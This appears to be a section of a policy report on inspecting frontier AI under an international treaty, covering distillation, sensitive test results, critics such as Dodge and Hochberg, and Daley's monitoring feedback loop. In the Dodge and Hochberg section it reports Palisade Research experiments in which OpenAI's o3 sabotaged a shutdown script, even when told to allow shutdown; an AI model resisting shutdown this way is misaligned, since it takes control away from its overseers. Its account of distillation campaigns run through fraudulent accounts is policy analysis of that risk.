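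Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on 30 November and warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He asked the AI Security Institute to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

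Checking how developers manage risk is a much smaller demand than testing whether a model exceeds a capability limit. A national institute or a private auditor could do the checking. The announcement mentions neither a ban nor governments' own military models. Burnham offered other countries the British institute's help in making frontier models safe, which could spread testing skills without opening any British model to foreigners.

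Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Neither signed the September call, led by Finland and Norway, for binding safety measures. An agreement modest enough for both to sign might still be useful if it established independent checks that later agreements could strengthen.

Countries that depend on foreign AI have a different interest in sovereignty, because inspection would give them more control over their own affairs. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Macron told the UN "we must build the capacity to audit these models". He wants every region to be able to examine the systems it uses, and he also wants France to compete to build them. If France succeeds in building frontier models, it will have more to lose from foreign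 inspectors.

### Copying a model through its answers

A tester who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train another model, a technique called distillation. The copy is imperfect, but making it costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch, and the tester doesn't need the original model's weights.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that, in talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. One American official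 told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

A capability test would yield far fewer answers than a distillation campaign. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported campaigns totaling more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Inspectors who gave a model 600 tasks and allowed ten attempts at each would collect 6,000 answers, less than 0.04% of the 16 million.

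But a few good answers can be valuable. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a smaller, openly published model on 1,000 questions and a Google model's written reasoning for each. Its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%. The model probably had much of the ability already, and the examples taught it to reason at greater length. A rival with a strong model of its own could benefit in the same way. Even the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' three access levels gives testers a model's written reasoning, which many companies show customers only in summary.

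Inspection would add little to the risk for a model that anyone can already pay to use, but much more for a military model that no foreigner has ever queried. If the model exceeded the limit, its answers could also help another state build one like it, so the test would spread the ability the treaty was meant to prevent.

A test that revealed only the verdict would prevent most of this, but would make the testers' mistakes harder to notice. The accusations also create a political obstacle, because a government that accuses Chinese companies of copying American models through ordinary customer accounts would struggle to explain why Chinese inspectors should have better access.

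### When the result is itself a secret

Some test results are dangerous to share. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

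If international inspectors had run those tests, any inspector could have taken home a method of attacking encryption that engineers had not yet replaced. Under Article X of MIRI's draft, the CTB might have had to give the results to both the United States and China. The American government would then have had to choose between sharing the discovery with its main rival and breaking the agreement.

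Even a verdict without supporting details could reveal sensitive information. If a government learns that a model has broken a particular cipher, it knows that the cipher has a weakness. It can look for the weakness itself, or stop using the cipher and deprive the model's owner of an intelligence source.

Testers could reduce this risk by using problems whose answers they already know, such as ciphers they have invented and deliberately weakened. These tests would show how capable a model is without exposing real communications. But a model working on realistic tasks might still find an unexpected flaw, so a treaty would need a rule about who is told first. When researchers find a flaw in commercial software, they usually tell the maker before the public. States would find such a rule harder to follow, because an intelligence agency may want to exploit a flaw rather than have it repaired.

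### Dodge and Hochberg's case against arms control

Some critics would refuse inspection even if it exposed nothing. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. They say American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China would then, in their view, benefit from slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up.

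They also consider AI impossible to inspect, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon with "no inspectable change in inventory", and because computing time, weights and engineering talent are hard to inspect or cap. They see the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025, as an attempt to set the rules and spread technology to China and its allies. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States to deny its adversaries chips, chip-making tools, cloud computing and skilled staff, and to develop AI as quickly as possible.

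Dodge and Hochberg's argument about unequal enforcement has some force. A lawsuit, a journalist or an employee could expose a violation in the United States, and each is less likely to expose one in China. The Soviet Union ran a secret germ weapons programme while it belonged to the treaty that banned such weapons. But the record is less one-sided than they suggest. Many of the apparent Soviet violations of the nuclear test limit came from errors in American measurement, and US law lets the president refuse inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, which does not allow such refusals.

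The claim that AI leaves nothing to inspect is stronger against rules on how people use a model, such as the understanding between Trump and Xi, than against a capability limit, which would cover the model however its owner used it. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking hardware. They concede that chip controls are leaky, citing alleged fraud in Singapore and Chinese customers who sought restricted chips through cloud services. If the United States cannot reliably track its chips abroad, both inspection and a policy of denial would be harder to carry out, but inspectors would at least have a right to look.

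Their point about the American lead is harder to answer. If a treaty set a fixed capability limit, China could catch up to that limit, and the lead, which CAISI estimated in April at about eight months, would disappear. To accept such a treaty, an American president would have to value the ban more than the lead.

Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge the danger from AI itself. They cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They call it incredibly important to find a way to control the spread of such technology. Their policy would restrict who has the most advanced AI but speed up its development in the United States, so it offers little protection if an American company loses control of its own system.

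### Daley's feedback loop

Daley supports monitoring but thinks it could undermine itself. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. A government that fears spying limits what inspectors may see. Limited access leaves doubt about compliance, which opponents at home use to demand stronger proof. That proof requires more access, which revives the fear of spying.

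Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips reports its electricity use every hour. Analysts in a rival country work out from the readings when its developers train models and how often their equipment fails. Its government then agrees to report only monthly totals, which are accurate to within 5%. A training run at MIRI's limit would take the site a little over a day and change the monthly total by about 4% at most, so it could be undetectable within the margin of error. The rival's legislature notices this and demands inspectors inside the building, which the government had originally refused.

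Coe and Vaynman explain why the least inspection one state would accept may exceed the most another would allow. According to Daley, better AI shifts both limits, because it helps inspectors detect violations but also helps them infer secrets from harmless data, including data they collected years earlier. A government therefore has to consider what inspectors might infer from today's records with future systems, and better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach.

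The doubts can be genuine and still serve a political purpose. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it would be, so critics could always assume the conditions that made cheating easiest. Opponents of an AI treaty could likewise treat every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that the treaty was unenforceable.

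Daley's evidence is mostly historical, but the loop has also reversed in the past. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 reduced doubts about nuclear tests and helped the United States and the Soviet Union accept a treaty. Testing a finished model, however, would expose more valuable secrets than the monitoring of computing that Daley describes, so fear of spying would probably limit access sooner.

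### What supporters of inspection reply

Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is for the equipment to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, so that inspections don't rely only on inspectors' promises to ignore what they don't need. The inspected state should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Before an agreement, experts would test how much information the system leaked when someone asked it many questions or combined its answers with other data. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state.

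Daley would also have experts test the doubts. A panel with security clearance could try the proposed ways of cheating under conditions agreed beforehand, then publish its conclusions and error margins but keep the methods secret. A legislator who claimed that a rival could hide a large training run would then have to address the measured probability of doing so. This would help only if both governments trusted the panel. Daley expects his remedies to slow the loop but not end it.

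His bargain also depends on what each state expects to gain from a lead. States may exchange warnings if they expect any lead to be small and temporary. A leading state that expects a lasting advantage has little reason to join, and some governments may expect superintelligence to give them one.

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to IFP, their letter rests on three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and having the option to slow down is a good response. IFP finds empirical support for the first claim. In one research project, for example, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given similar time. IFP finds the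 other two claims plausible but harder to measure, and notes that the letter gives no specific justification for any of the three.

The signatories have inside knowledge of the technology, and a slowdown could cost their employers money, so their concern deserves some weight. But they asked for the ability to slow down rather than a ban, and their request could lead to many different policies. IFP's own version would still allow much faster progress than today's. It recommends funding research on verification, including a fully verifiable data centre, tightening controls on chips, and helping American companies prevent distillation. The United States could do all of this before deciding whether to give foreign inspectors access to its military models.

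Other supporters think existing tools are nearly sufficient. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors alongside staff in laboratories and data centres to question employees and examine equipment. It compares hiding a training run from these inspectors to taking off from an airport without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison fits large training runs at known sites better than it fits a finished model running on a few chips at a military base.

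Supporters of a ban also argue that leaders who feared extinction would accept the loss of secrecy, since reducing the chance of everyone's death by even one percentage point would outweigh a great many military secrets. The nuclear record only partly supports this argument. In early 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had good reason to fear a nuclear war, but their governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

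Superintelligence might be different because it could destroy the country that built it. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, G is the advantage a state gains by cheating successfully. If every government were certain that superintelligence would destroy the country that built it, G would be negative, no state would want to cheat, and inspectors would be unnecessary.

Governments do not share that certainty. In September 2026, Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Two months later, *Qiushi* treated it as a serious possibility. A leader who saw a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of dominating the world might still be tempted to cheat. Other governments could not know what that leader believed, so even those that feared extinction would want inspectors inside their rivals' military sites and would have to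 decide whether to admit inspectors to their own.
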